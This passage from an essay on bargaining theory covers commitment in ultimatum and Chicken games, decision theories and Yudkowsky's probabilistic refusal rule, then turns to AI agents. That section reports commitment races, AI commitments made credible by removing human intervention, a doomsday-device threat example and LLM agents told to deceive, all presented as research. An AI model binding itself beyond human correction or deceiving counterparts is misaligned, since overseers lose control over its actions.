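The €12 experiment doesn't test these pessimistic predictions directly, since its commitments were free and never failed. But some proposers committed to half when the theory says they should have stayed flexible, and most of them did no harm by it. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders could choose how costly it would be to back down. Knowing what the proposer had committed to made no difference to the responders' commitments. People may therefore be less calculating about the risk of an impasse than any of these models assume.

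*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) analyses groups of three or more whose members can each try to commit to a minimum share before voting. If the group needs unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone makes the most aggressive demand possible and hopes that all the others' commitments fail. An equilibrium without delay exists only if commitments are reliable enough, and the required reliability rises with the number of members.

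In their model, the delay disappears if the group can act even when one member is opposed. The proposer leaves out whoever demands the most, so the members compete to ask for less. A bargain between Ann and Ben needs the consent of both, so neither faces this pressure to ask for less.

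## Whether to yield to an ultimatum that can no longer change

Suppose Ann's commitment has worked. She can't take less than $9 of the $10, and Ben knows this before he has bound himself to anything. He can have $1 or nothing. There is a serious argument that he should, at least sometimes, turn the dollar down, even though taking it seems the obvious choice.

### The case for taking the dollar

According to causal decision theory, the standard academic theory of rational choice, people should choose the act whose effects they expect to be best, and treat anything the act can't affect as given. Ann has already made her demand, so Ben should take the dollar, or even a cent if that is all she has left him. According to evidential decision theory, the main rival, people should choose the act they would be most glad to learn they had done. Ben should still accept, because he already knows the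 demand and would learn from refusing only that he had lost a dollar.

Refusing to yield is plainly silly when the obstacle would have been the same however people behaved. A farmer whose field produces very little grain still harvests it, even if he deserved more, and a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards him gets out of the way.

Causal decision theory doesn't imply that Ben should want to be someone who yields. If he could visibly bind himself beforehand to refuse anything under $5, the theory would recommend doing so, because that would cause Ann to offer more. But if he hasn't done so by the time she commits herself, it recommends taking the dollar.

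### What a refusal is aimed at

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that this reasoning misidentifies Ben's opponent. A rock can't respond to a refusal, but somebody may have decided to become that rock after considering what Ben would do. The commenter wrote, "Refusing in the ultimatum game punishes the prior decision to be unfair".

Ann's expectation of a refusal can change that decision, but the refusal itself comes too late to do so. If she expects Ben to refuse, she gains nothing by making herself immovable and does better to ask for $5. Ben's readiness to refuse therefore benefits him if it deters her from making herself immovable, and costs him a dollar if she does so anyway.

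Logical decision theories turn this thought into a general account of choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, devised an early one, timeless decision theory. On these theories, Ben should treat his choice as the output of a method of deciding, and Ann may have predicted that output before he used the method. He should pick the output that is best for him, counting its influence on her prediction. In the versions that philosophers call updateless, he keeps counting that influence even after he has seen her demand. In effect he chooses a policy, a rule for responding to every kind of opponent, and judges it by its results over all of them. An updateless decision theorist therefore acts as if he had bound himself to refuse, something a causal decision theorist may wish he had done himself.

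This doesn't settle what Ben should hold out for. If Ann follows causal decision theory and can predict him perfectly, his best policy is to make the fixed demand himself by refusing anything under $9, and she will give him $9. If both follow a logical decision theory, each has the same reason to hold firm, and nobody seems to have derived from the theory alone what they would do. Yudkowsky has said that he has no derivation from first principles. He proposes starting from a division that Ben considers fair, usually an even one, and trying to ensure that nobody gains by demanding more.

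### How many rocks had a choice

Whether refusing is worth its cost depends on whom Ben meets. Suppose a share m of his opponents are opportunists who know his policy. They become rocks that demand $9 if he yields to rocks, and offer him $5 if he refuses. The rest of his opponents are rocks that demand $9 whatever his policy is.

If Ben yields, he gets $1 from everyone. If he refuses, he gets $5 from each opportunist and nothing from the others, an average of 5m dollars, where m is the share of opportunists. Refusing is therefore better when m is above 20 per cent. He averages $2.50 by refusing if half of them are opportunists, but only 50 cents if one in ten are, in which case he should have yielded.

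If the policy works, though, the opportunists all offer $5, so every rock Ben meets is one he could never have deterred. Each time he turns down a dollar, he can be sure that that refusal achieves nothing. The policy still earns him more on average if m is above 20 per cent, because he gets the $5 offers only by being someone who refuses.

Outright refusal is harder to justify against modest demands. If the rocks demand $6, Ben gives up $4 each time he refuses one, so refusing makes sense only if he believes that more than 80 per cent of his opponents are opportunists.

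### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's rule reduces this loss. He presented it in a work of fiction in which children divide twelve sweets, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it with $10 to divide. Ben accepts any offer that gives him at least what he thinks is fair, here $5. If Ann demands $6, he accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Her average is just under $6 × 5/6, or $5, which is less than the $5 she would get by asking for half.

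For a demand of D dollars, the probability is just under 5/D. Ben goes a little further below that figure as the demand rises, so that Ann always does worse by asking for more. The rule gives the following results, where the last two columns show how large m must be before each policy earns Ben more than always yielding:

| Rock demands | Ben accepts just under | Ben's average from a rock | He would get by yielding | Outright refusal pays if m is above | Yudkowsky's rule pays if m is above |
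|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $4 | 80% | 40% |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $3 | 60% | 30% |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $2 | 40% | 20% |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $1 | 20% | 10% |

The rule costs Ben an average of 67 cents, compared with yielding, when a rock demands $6, and 44 cents when it demands $9. Outright refusal would cost him $4 in the first case and $1 in the second. Both policies deter the opportunists, but under the rule Ben still gets some money from the other rocks, so it needs only half as many opportunists to be worthwhile.

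Yudkowsky's rule also wastes less money when people honestly disagree. Suppose again that Ann thinks the Nash solution entitles her to $6.67 and Ben thinks they should get equal amounts. Under Lee's graduated penalties, this disagreement would cost them half the money. If Ben instead sees Ann's demand first and follows Yudkowsky's rule, he accepts about three times in four, so she averages $5 and he averages $2.50. They still lose a quarter of the money, but Ann can't gain by exaggerating what she thinks is fair.

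The rule works only if Ann knows how Ben will respond. Suppose he accepts 70 per cent of demands for $7, so she averages $4.90 against him. If she can't tell responders apart, and more than one in 14 accepts 90 per cent of these demands while the rest respond like Ben, she averages more than $5 by demanding $7 from everyone. The harsher responders would have to refuse more often to make up for the lenient ones. This might help explain why the Californian students accepted low offers much less often than the rule allows.

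A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that the rule would not sway an opponent who had fixed his demand before hearing of it. Ben would then have to decide whether to follow through on a statement that no longer served any purpose. The commenter also thought that a plain refusal to take less than half would give a rational proposer the same incentive, without tempting an optimistic one to gamble on a lucky roll. The commenter is right about deterrence, but overlooks what the rule saves Ben when he meets an opponent he can't deter.

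He also has to prove that he will obey the dice. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use the rule at work. An employee of a financial technology company gave the boss a schedule of the probability of staying after each possible performance rating: 100 per cent for the best, 90 for an average one, 70 for below average and 50 for a formal improvement plan. The employee was rated average and rolled a six on a ten-sided die, which meant staying. The boss didn't watch the roll and had turned down an offer to make it checkable. We can't tell whether the schedule affected the rating. A commenter warned that in many workplaces, colleagues would stop trusting an employee who did this.

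### The same rule in Chicken

An outright refusal to yield can be ruinous in Chicken, so refusing only occasionally makes a much bigger difference there. Suppose that when only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, both get 0, and if neither does, both lose 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Ben considers fair.

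If Ann can't swerve and Ben swerves with probability p, her average is 5p − 100(1 − p), which is below 2 if p is below about 97.1 per cent. Ben therefore swerves 97 per cent of the time. This gives Ann an average of 1.85, so she would have done better with the coin.

He averages about −4 against an immovable driver, compared with −1 if he always swerves and −100 if he never does. By the same calculation as before, the rule benefits him if more than about half of his opponents are opportunists who would otherwise have tossed the coin. Never swerving benefits him only if more than 97 per cent of them are.

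A worse crash barely changes the case for the rule. If each driver loses 10,000 in a crash, Ben needs to refuse only about three times in 10,000, and his average payoff against an immovable driver is still about −4. But he has to know roughly what Ann could gain and lose. If winning is worth more to her than he thinks, he may yield often enough for her to gain by committing.

### The rocks that nobody could have deterred

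If Ben's policy is perfectly effective, he only ever has to refuse rocks that he couldn't have deterred, so refusing achieves nothing. Lee reported this as a possibly fatal flaw in April 2025, because it raises the question of why Ben shouldn't yield to just those rocks.

The exception Lee described applies only to a party that became a rock before realising that the other side would make an exception. Anyone who learned this first, by simulating the other side or in some other way, doesn't qualify. So it seems the exception can't encourage anyone to become a rock, at least in a first round of dealings, because it excludes everyone who knew about it beforehand.

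If half of Ben's opponents are opportunists and the rocks demand $9, his averages are as follows:

| Ben's policy | His average |
|---|---|
| Always yield | $1.00 |
| Always refuse | $2.50 |
| Yudkowsky's rule | $2.78 |
| Yield only to rocks that didn't foresee it | $3.00 |

The exception wins for any m below 100 per cent, because Ben gets $5 from every opportunist and $1 from everyone else.

This is awkward for Lee's solution. A party that makes itself a rock gets $9 if it doesn't know that doing so will earn it money, but nothing if it does so for that reason. Parties may therefore gain, once again, by committing themselves before they have thought about each other, which is the worry in *The Commitment Races problem*.

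The commenter had already argued that Ben may know nothing about the history of the rock in front of him. Opportunists who expect him to spare innocent rocks will try to look like them, much as Abreu and Gul's flexible bargainers imitate obstinate ones. If Ben knows that most rocks are opportunists whose origins are perfectly concealed, he has reason to suspect every rock and refuse them all, and the disguise stops working because too many opportunists have used it.

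If Ann can disguise herself perfectly, Ben has to treat all rocks the same way. The earlier calculation then applies, and he should refuse if m is above 20 per cent, or follow Yudkowsky's rule if it is above 10. If the disguise is imperfect, the exception may still work. Suppose Ben always recognises an innocent rock but only sometimes sees through a disguise. A disguised Ann gets $9 if she fools him and nothing if she doesn't, so she prefers to ask openly for $5 unless she can fool him more than 56 per cent of the time. The exception is therefore safe if Ben catches at least 45 per cent of disguises.

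If Ben catches fewer, all the opportunists disguise themselves. When half of his opponents are opportunists and he catches one disguise in five, he averages 90 cents, less than he would get by yielding to everybody.

The reply is therefore strong among people, who can rarely verify why someone became immovable. It is weaker for the bargainers Lee had in mind, which learn about each other by simulation. A party that could inspect a rock's whole history could tell whether it was innocent. Lee pointed out, however, that real agents come from processes as complicated as evolution, which would be hard to reproduce.

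### Influence between parties that have never met

Perhaps very few rocks are innocent in the required sense. Even if Ann has never heard of Ben, if she made herself immovable because she expected people in general to yield, she was responding to a general habit of yielding, and Ben's policy is part of that habit. On this view, he should yield only to rocks that nobody made in the hope that someone would yield, such as the boulder and the poor field.

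Lee and the commenter disagreed about when one party's policy begins to influence another's decision. In Lee's original model, this influence begins only when one party deliberately simulates the other and sees its commitment. A party that irrevocably fixed its ultimatum before then wasn't responding to Ben's policy, so Ben loses a dollar and gains nothing by refusing the offer. Lee understood the commenter to believe that such influence is much more common, so that refusing unfair offers makes them rarer even among minds too simple to simulate the refuser.

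This seemed impossible to Lee at first, but Lee then suggested that a complex mind may make its decisions with simpler procedures, and that a simpler mind might be able to imagine some of these and respond to them. Lee acknowledged that the commenter's account might be better, and became less certain that commitment races end fairly.

The case for refusing also depends on how many other people refuse. Suppose some responders refuse every rock, the rest yield, and Ann can't tell which are which. Becoming a rock that demands $9 is then profitable for her only if fewer than about 44 per cent of responders refuse, the same limit as when she suspected a blindfold.

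One more refuser makes no difference unless the share of responders who refuse is already close to 44 per cent. A causal decision theorist will therefore say that Ben, one responder among many, should take his dollar. On a logical decision theory, Ben's choice also settles what everyone who reasons as he does will choose. If there are enough of them to bring the share of refusers above 44 per cent, they should all refuse. If they make up only a tenth of responders and everyone else yields, refusing would deter nobody, and they should take the dollar too. So even someone who accepts the theory can't tell whether to refuse without knowing how many others reason the same way, and nobody has measured that.

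Refusing low offers can benefit a responder without any unusual form of influence if people can learn each other's habits. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, compared several models of how people might have evolved to refuse unfair offers. In one, which Nowak and colleagues published in 2000, proposers can find out how little a responder will accept. Responders still lose the amount offered each time they refuse, but those who accept less also receive smaller offers, so a habit of refusing low offers can be an advantage.

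In two other models, refusing never benefits the refuser, but it persists because selection acts slowly against mistakes that lose little. A responder who turns down €1 out of €10 loses €1, while a proposer who offers €1 when €2 would have been enough loses the €8 they would have kept. But Akdeniz and van Veelen found that most of the apparent fairness in these models came from how the models generated new strategies. They drew new minimum demands from the whole range between nothing and all the money. These demands averaged half the money, so random change kept pushing the minimum up. When new strategies differed only slightly from old ones, offers and minimum demands were lower.

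These models also predict that the most common minimum is zero and that higher minimums are steadily rarer. Experiments don't find this pattern, which makes it more likely that refusing evolved because it improved the offers people received. But the benefit in Nowak's model comes from proposers learning what a responder will accept, which is an ordinary causal effect, so the model doesn't support the idea that a refusal can influence someone who has never heard of the refuser.

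### Whether people treat a rock differently

If people refuse low offers to discourage unfair decisions, they should accept a low offer that nobody decided on. Blount (1995) reported one of the first tests of this in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, which Cooper and Kagel (2009) describe in their survey, *Other Regarding Preferences*. Before learning which role they would have, participants stated the smallest offer they would accept. Depending on the group, the proposer chose the offer, a third person with no stake in the result chose it, or a computer generated it at random.

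Participants were willing to accept less from the computer than from the proposer. They treated the third person's offers much like the proposer's, with no statistically significant difference. This counts slightly against the view that people are trying to remove the profit from unfairness, because the third person had no profit to lose. People may instead object to someone choosing to give them little. If so, Ann may still be refused when someone else sets her demand, although delegates did help proposers in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment.

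In a second version, participants knew that they would be responders, saw the distribution from which the offers came, and had the proposal in an envelope attached to their papers. The share willing to take $1 or less from a proposer rose from a little under 35 per cent to over 60 per cent, according to Cooper and Kagel's reading of Blount's graphs. Blount thought that these conditions led people to reason more directly in terms of self-interest. Moving from the first version to the second resembles moving from choosing a policy to facing a particular demand, but the versions differed in several ways, so it's hard to know which differences mattered. Even in the second version, participants were willing to accept lower offers from the computer than from a proposer.

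A model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 explains refusals without any reference to decisions. In their model, people care about their own money but also dislike having less than others. If Ben gets x and Ann gets the larger amount y, his utility is

x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much he minds being behind. An offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 6α to him, so he refuses it if α is above one third. An offer of $1 is worth 1 − 8α, and he refuses it if α is above one eighth. The formula contains nothing about how the offer came about, so this Ben treats a person and a rock in exactly the same way.

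Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, showed that dislike of inequality can't fully explain why people refuse offers, though it may account for some refusals. Responders refused identical offers at systematically different rates, depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Arbital's point that people are more lenient when the proposer couldn't have offered more comes from this study.

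People also consider how much they would lose by refusing. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment in the Slovak Republic in which Slonim and Roth varied the amount to be divided. Responders refused 26 per cent of offers below half when the sum was smallest, and 14 per cent when it was largest, at three times the middle sum of a month's wages. The thresholds for m stay the same if every amount in the example is multiplied by a thousand, so someone who applied the policy strictly and cared only about average winnings would have been no more willing to yield when the sum was larger.

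In both Blount's experiment and that of Falk and colleagues, chance or the experimenter limited what the responder could get. Neither experiment included a proposer who had deliberately given up the option of making a better offer. The results suggest that people would be lenient towards Ann if she had never had a choice, but they don't show how people would treat her if she had given up that choice herself, especially if they could see her do it.

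## Artificial agents and the race to commit first

People find it hard to bind themselves to a demand, because somebody can usually release them, and hard to prove they have done so. A software agent might avoid both problems. If Ann were a program, she might rewrite her code so that she couldn't accept less than $9, and then let Ben read it. Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that this ability could make bargaining between such agents more dangerous than between people.

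Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, who choose by expected results alone and don't care whether someone's bad behavior created their options. If Ann has bound herself to demanding $9 purely to exploit Ben, a consequentialist Ben takes the remaining dollar anyway. If Ann is also a consequentialist and expects this, she binds herself. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them, since a child who hands over his lunch money can expect more bullying, but it may not when the stakes are very high.

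An artificial agent can gain by committing before it learns what others have committed to. It would also gain by thinking longer, because it might discover that its demand is reckless. Kokotajlo expects agents to stop thinking too early, because each does better by stopping sooner, even though they would all do better if they all kept learning. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. Their standards of fairness differ slightly, so they end up at war when they meet many years later.

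### What it means to be first

In this argument, an agent commits first if the other agent knows of or predicts its commitment before making their own. Suppose Ann fixes her demand on Monday and Ben fixes his on Friday. Ann is first if Ben learns of her demand on Thursday, but her four-day lead gains her nothing if he has never thought about her. When agents can predict each other, the one that commits later may even count as first. If Ben works out today that a system nobody has built yet will insist on $9, and he adjusts his demand to that, the unbuilt system is first.

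A consequentialist can therefore lose the race by thinking, because while Ben models the other side, he may discover a commitment and give in to it. Kokotajlo adds that adopting an updateless decision theory amounts to making many commitments at once, so he expects consequentialists to be tempted to adopt such a theory as soon as they can.

He gives several reasons why the problem could be worse for machines than for people. A machine can make a drastic commitment by changing its code, whereas people can rarely commit themselves for life at will. Others may be able to inspect or simulate a machine's reasoning, which would make bluffing impossible and true commitments easy to believe. Some machines may also be hard to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for their reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her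 candy, but who fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it.

A program that commits itself by rewriting its own code can undo the commitment by rewriting the code again, unless it gives up that power. A developer who can edit the program is in the same position as the third party who held the house buyer's bet. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI agent's commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over more decisions to machines. The same report warns that others can exploit an inflexible commitment even when it is generous. Its example from outside AI is the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose offer of unlimited shrimp has been partly blamed for its bankruptcy.

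Kokotajlo's argument doesn't apply to an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule of refusal, because such an agent cares how a demand came about. Replying to Yudkowsky, he agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he worried about the agents people will actually build. Experts asked what rationality is would offer causal or evidential decision theory, or Nash equilibrium, and a system might absorb such ideas early. It might already be racing to commit first by the time it could make itself wiser.

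In a later exchange, Kokotajlo offered as a reason for optimism that the more an agent expects to meet others who refuse to let anyone exploit them, the less it gains by committing to a greedy demand. A critic answered that greedy agents could reason in the same way. An agent that softens its demand whenever others resist loses bargaining power, so it too may commit never to compromise. Kokotajlo largely accepted this and doesn't consider the problem solved.

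### Whether there is any hurry

Lee disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about how much time an agent has to commit. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an agent has only two deadlines. It must decide before it simulates the other side and learns its commitment, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that nobody else could simulate it, even with a computer the size of a galaxy. Neither deadline is close, so an agent can spend as long as it likes on game theory if it doesn't simulate the other side until it has finished.

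This would remove the conflict between thinking and committing, but only if an agent can separate the two kinds of thinking, as Lee acknowledged on 13 April 2025. An agent working out what to demand might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so expose itself to a threat it never meant to look at. Lee still expected agents to be able to avoid this, but was no longer very certain.

A commitment to ignore anything learned by accident would help, as Lee noted. But the agent would have to make it before thinking much about the other side, which is when Kokotajlo expects agents to make bad commitments. It would at least be less dangerous than committing to demand $9. Kokotajlo has also suggested that agents could keep reasoning but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might have committed to.

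Under Lee's plan, the agent must also choose a demand compatible with those others are likely to make. It can put off simulating a particular opponent, but it still needs a forecast of opponents in general. Like Ben with his blindfold, it may end up guessing the demand it was trying not to know.

### Programs that read each other

So far, each agent has committed itself to a fixed demand. An agent whose code others can read could also commit itself to a rule that depends on what it reads in theirs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the possibilities with two charitable funds that have $10,000 each. Both funds value a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and doesn't care about the other town. Their payoffs, in thousands of units, are these:

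| | Fund 2: climate | Fund 2: streets |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1: climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1: streets** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 40. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated.

Now suppose each fund submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then decides. One possible program gives the money to climate change if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cleans the streets. If both funds submit it, both get 40. A fund that submits anything else gets at most 30, because its rival's program then cleans the streets. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a result a program equilibrium in 2004, though several earlier writers had described the same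 idea.

A program of this kind for dividing $10 might read:

```
HALF(other program):
    if its text is identical to mine:
        demand $5
    otherwise:
        demand $9
```

If Ann and Ben both submit HALF, they get $5 each. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program demands $9 and she gets at most $1.

Reading code changes less here than it did for the two funds, because the even split was already an equilibrium of the Nash demand game. It does allow programs to punish anyone who departs from the agreed text, and this punishment can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose both programs demand $3 from a copy and $10 from anyone else. Each player gets $3 and $4 goes to waste, but neither can gain by submitting a different program. Of the 66 pairs of whole-dollar demands that total $10 or less, only eleven are equilibria in the ordinary demand game. All 66 are equilibria with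 programs like these, which may also assign different demands to the first and second player.

*A commitment folk theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, gives a general result of this kind for players who can make commitments that depend on one another's commitments, or choose not to commit. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states the version for programs, in which players who meet only once can sustain any possible payoffs that give each of them at least what they could secure alone. In the $10 game, neither player can secure any money alone, so the theorem permits every split.

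An agent that ignores its opponent can keep its advantage even when programs read each other's code. Suppose Ben submits a program that reads Ann's demand and takes what is left. Ann's best program then demands all $10, whatever it reads. The programs can see each other, but Ann and Ben choose them without seeing each other's choice, so the contest moves to the choice of programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this approach relies on the people who submit the programs being rational, and that it sidesteps the question of how an agent itself should reason.

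### When the programs differ

HALF demands $9 whenever the other program's text differs from its own. If Ann's programmer adds a blank line, both programs demand $9 and neither player gets anything, even though both programmers wanted an even split. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this fragility a serious practical limit, because two AI systems built for different purposes are very unlikely to have identical code.

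Changing what the program demands from strangers helps with one problem at the expense of another:

| Demand from anyone but a copy | Most that a different program can get | Two fair programs with different texts get |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | $1 each |
| $5 | $5 | $5 each |
| $9 | $1 | Nothing |

The program in the middle row demands $5 whatever it reads, so it has no need to read anything. It still clashes with a program whose author believes a fair share is $6.

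More robust programs respond to what the other program does, not to how it is written. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed one for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. The 1 per cent chance prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever, since it ends the chain of simulations after about a hundred steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. A version for the $10 could demand $5 one time in a hundred and otherwise copy the other side's demand. Anyone who always demanded $6 from it would get nothing, and anyone who always demanded $4 would get only $4.

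Other programs look for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies several, including DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the permitted length is great enough, even though each must first find a proof about the other. If a short enough proof that they cooperate exists, their searches will find it and they will cooperate. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so it can prove that the two programs cooperate.

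DupocBot can handle blank lines and unfamiliar programming styles, and nobody can exploit it. But it wouldn't settle a disagreement over shares. If Ann's program looks for a proof that Ben's will leave her $6.67, and his looks for a proof that hers will leave him $5, neither may find one, even if both search without error.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated what happens when programs get only partial information about each other. They used eight small programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and measured transparency as the proportion of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing an opponent with whom it would cooperate, and the probability it requires measures its caution. With caution at 0.8, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 one was, and every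 simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that required certainty could cooperate only under complete transparency. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 when the signals came from the programs' text instead of their behaviour.

So moderately cautious programs can cooperate even with quite poor information about each other. These figures depend on the chosen programs and payoffs, and come from a game in which the players agree on what cooperation means, so we can't use them to work out how much Ann and Ben would need to know to agree on a split.

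### Making a clash less costly

Agents that may never agree on what is fair could still agree to limit the damage when their demands clash. This is the idea behind safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on them in April 2026.

In one of the agenda's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A's program demands a 50 per cent share. B's demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. If these programs run as written, the result is catastrophe. Each agent can instead submit a renegotiation program, which makes the same demand but adds a clause. If the other program also has the clause and the demands clash, both agents try to seize control without using any doomsday device. If the other program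 lacks the clause, the original program runs unchanged. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, formalizes programs of this type.

Neither side has lowered its demand or accepted the other's idea of fairness, which is the attraction of the scheme. But a milder conflict may tempt an agent to demand more in the first place. Suppose B can ask for 50, which A will always accept, or for 80, which A may refuse. How likely A must be to give way before it is worth asking for 80 depends on what a refusal would cost B:

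| What B gets if A refuses | Asking for 80 is better if A gives way more than |
|---|---|
| 0 (doomsday) | 62.5% of the time |
| 20 (an ordinary struggle) | 50% of the time |
| 50 (as much as by conceding) | 0% of the time |

A therefore has reason to agree to the clause only if doing so doesn't raise B's demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls one version of this condition participation independence, meaning that B demands exactly what it would have demanded if A had refused the clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent will prefer to take part and neither will end up worse off than if it had conceded to the other's demand. If A demands 50 and B demands 80, A would then get at least 20 and B at least 50.

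Their assumptions are demanding. The agents commit independently, they don't expect others to punish them for taking part, and each can check exactly how the other's program would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. That check is much harder than what Schelling's seller had to do, which was only to read the buyer's bet. The agents may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would give them something new to bargain over. The agenda treats all of these as open problems, and it reports that one of the published algorithms can be exploited because it offers its fallback unconditionally.

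### Letting commitments bind later

None of this helps agents whose existing commitments don't allow such a clause. The agenda describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could promise to withdraw if their demands clashed, but then each would fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

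One proposal is to delay when commitments bind. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and could withdraw them during a fixed period. Suppose the period is a minute and Ann registers a demand for $9. A second later, Ben registers the same demand without having seen hers. Both then learn who was first. The rules allow only Ben, who came second, to make his final decision depend on Ann's, so he can withdraw if she doesn't. If he does, she gets $9 and he can take the remaining $1 instead of getting nothing.

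Both must submit their final decisions in a coded form that nobody can read until the minute is over, and anyone who learns a decision early may cancel the commitment. Without these rules, Ann could prove in advance that she wouldn't withdraw, and a new race would begin.

The delay would also have helped Schelling's correspondents. If letters take two days and an oath binds its writer only after three, each has a day to read the other's letter and reconsider. But the first to sign still takes nearly everything, so the scheme prevents deadlock without making the split fairer. Ben could also refuse to withdraw, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Above all, agents would have to use only the shared system, since the delay is useless if Ann can bind herself convincingly elsewhere.

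The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that training AI systems to delay dangerous commitments could also delay useful ones. For example, some safe Pareto improvements may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### What existing systems have done

These schemes are designs for future agents. Experiments with existing AI systems have mostly tested the more basic skill of predicting what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds of a game against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers then ran the programs to check the answers.

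To prevent the models from relying on helpful names and comments, the researchers also tested them on two altered sets. In one they removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In the other they scrambled every name in the code. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
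| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best model was therefore wrong about one program in eight, or one in six when the names were scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. But predicting ten rounds against a harmless opponent is much easier than verifying a commitment, which requires knowing how a program would respond to anything an opponent might try.

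In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. In each stage, the agents wrote new programs, which then played ten rounds. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and the new programs could read each other's code during play. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to also avoid deception and exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

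The agents reacted to each other. From the second stage on, a language model acting as judge classified only 9.9 per cent of their strategic responses as independent of what the opponent had done. But although the agents could make commitments that depended on each other's code, their programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents increasingly settled on simple strategies that responded to earlier moves, such as tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

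Agents instructed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. In simulations where successful types spread, populations playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

Neither game involves dividing a pie, so we can't learn from the experiment whether such agents would settle on half. The agents also didn't bind themselves in any lasting way. The experimenters' software ran whatever program an agent submitted, much as Poulsen's computer held players to their demands, but the agent could write a different program at the next stage.

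Evidence on the more elaborate schemes is thinner. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a good deal of background material. It described this as an anecdotal impression, gave no figures, and planned to run systematic tests.

AI systems have made more progress with formal proof. Duclaux and colleagues used language-model agents to write most of about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics over roughly two months. A separate program checked each step, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote the proofs. The results include proofs of how nearly every pair of the team's eight programs behaves. How the remaining pairs behave depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

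This is strong evidence that AI systems can help to verify commitments made by very small programs. It doesn't extend to large language models, whose behaviour depends on a neural network rather than a few lines of readable logic. Duclaux and colleagues describe extending verification to these models as work still to be done. A language model can already submit a short program that demands $5 and let others check it, but they also need to know that neither the model nor whoever controls it can replace the program afterwards.
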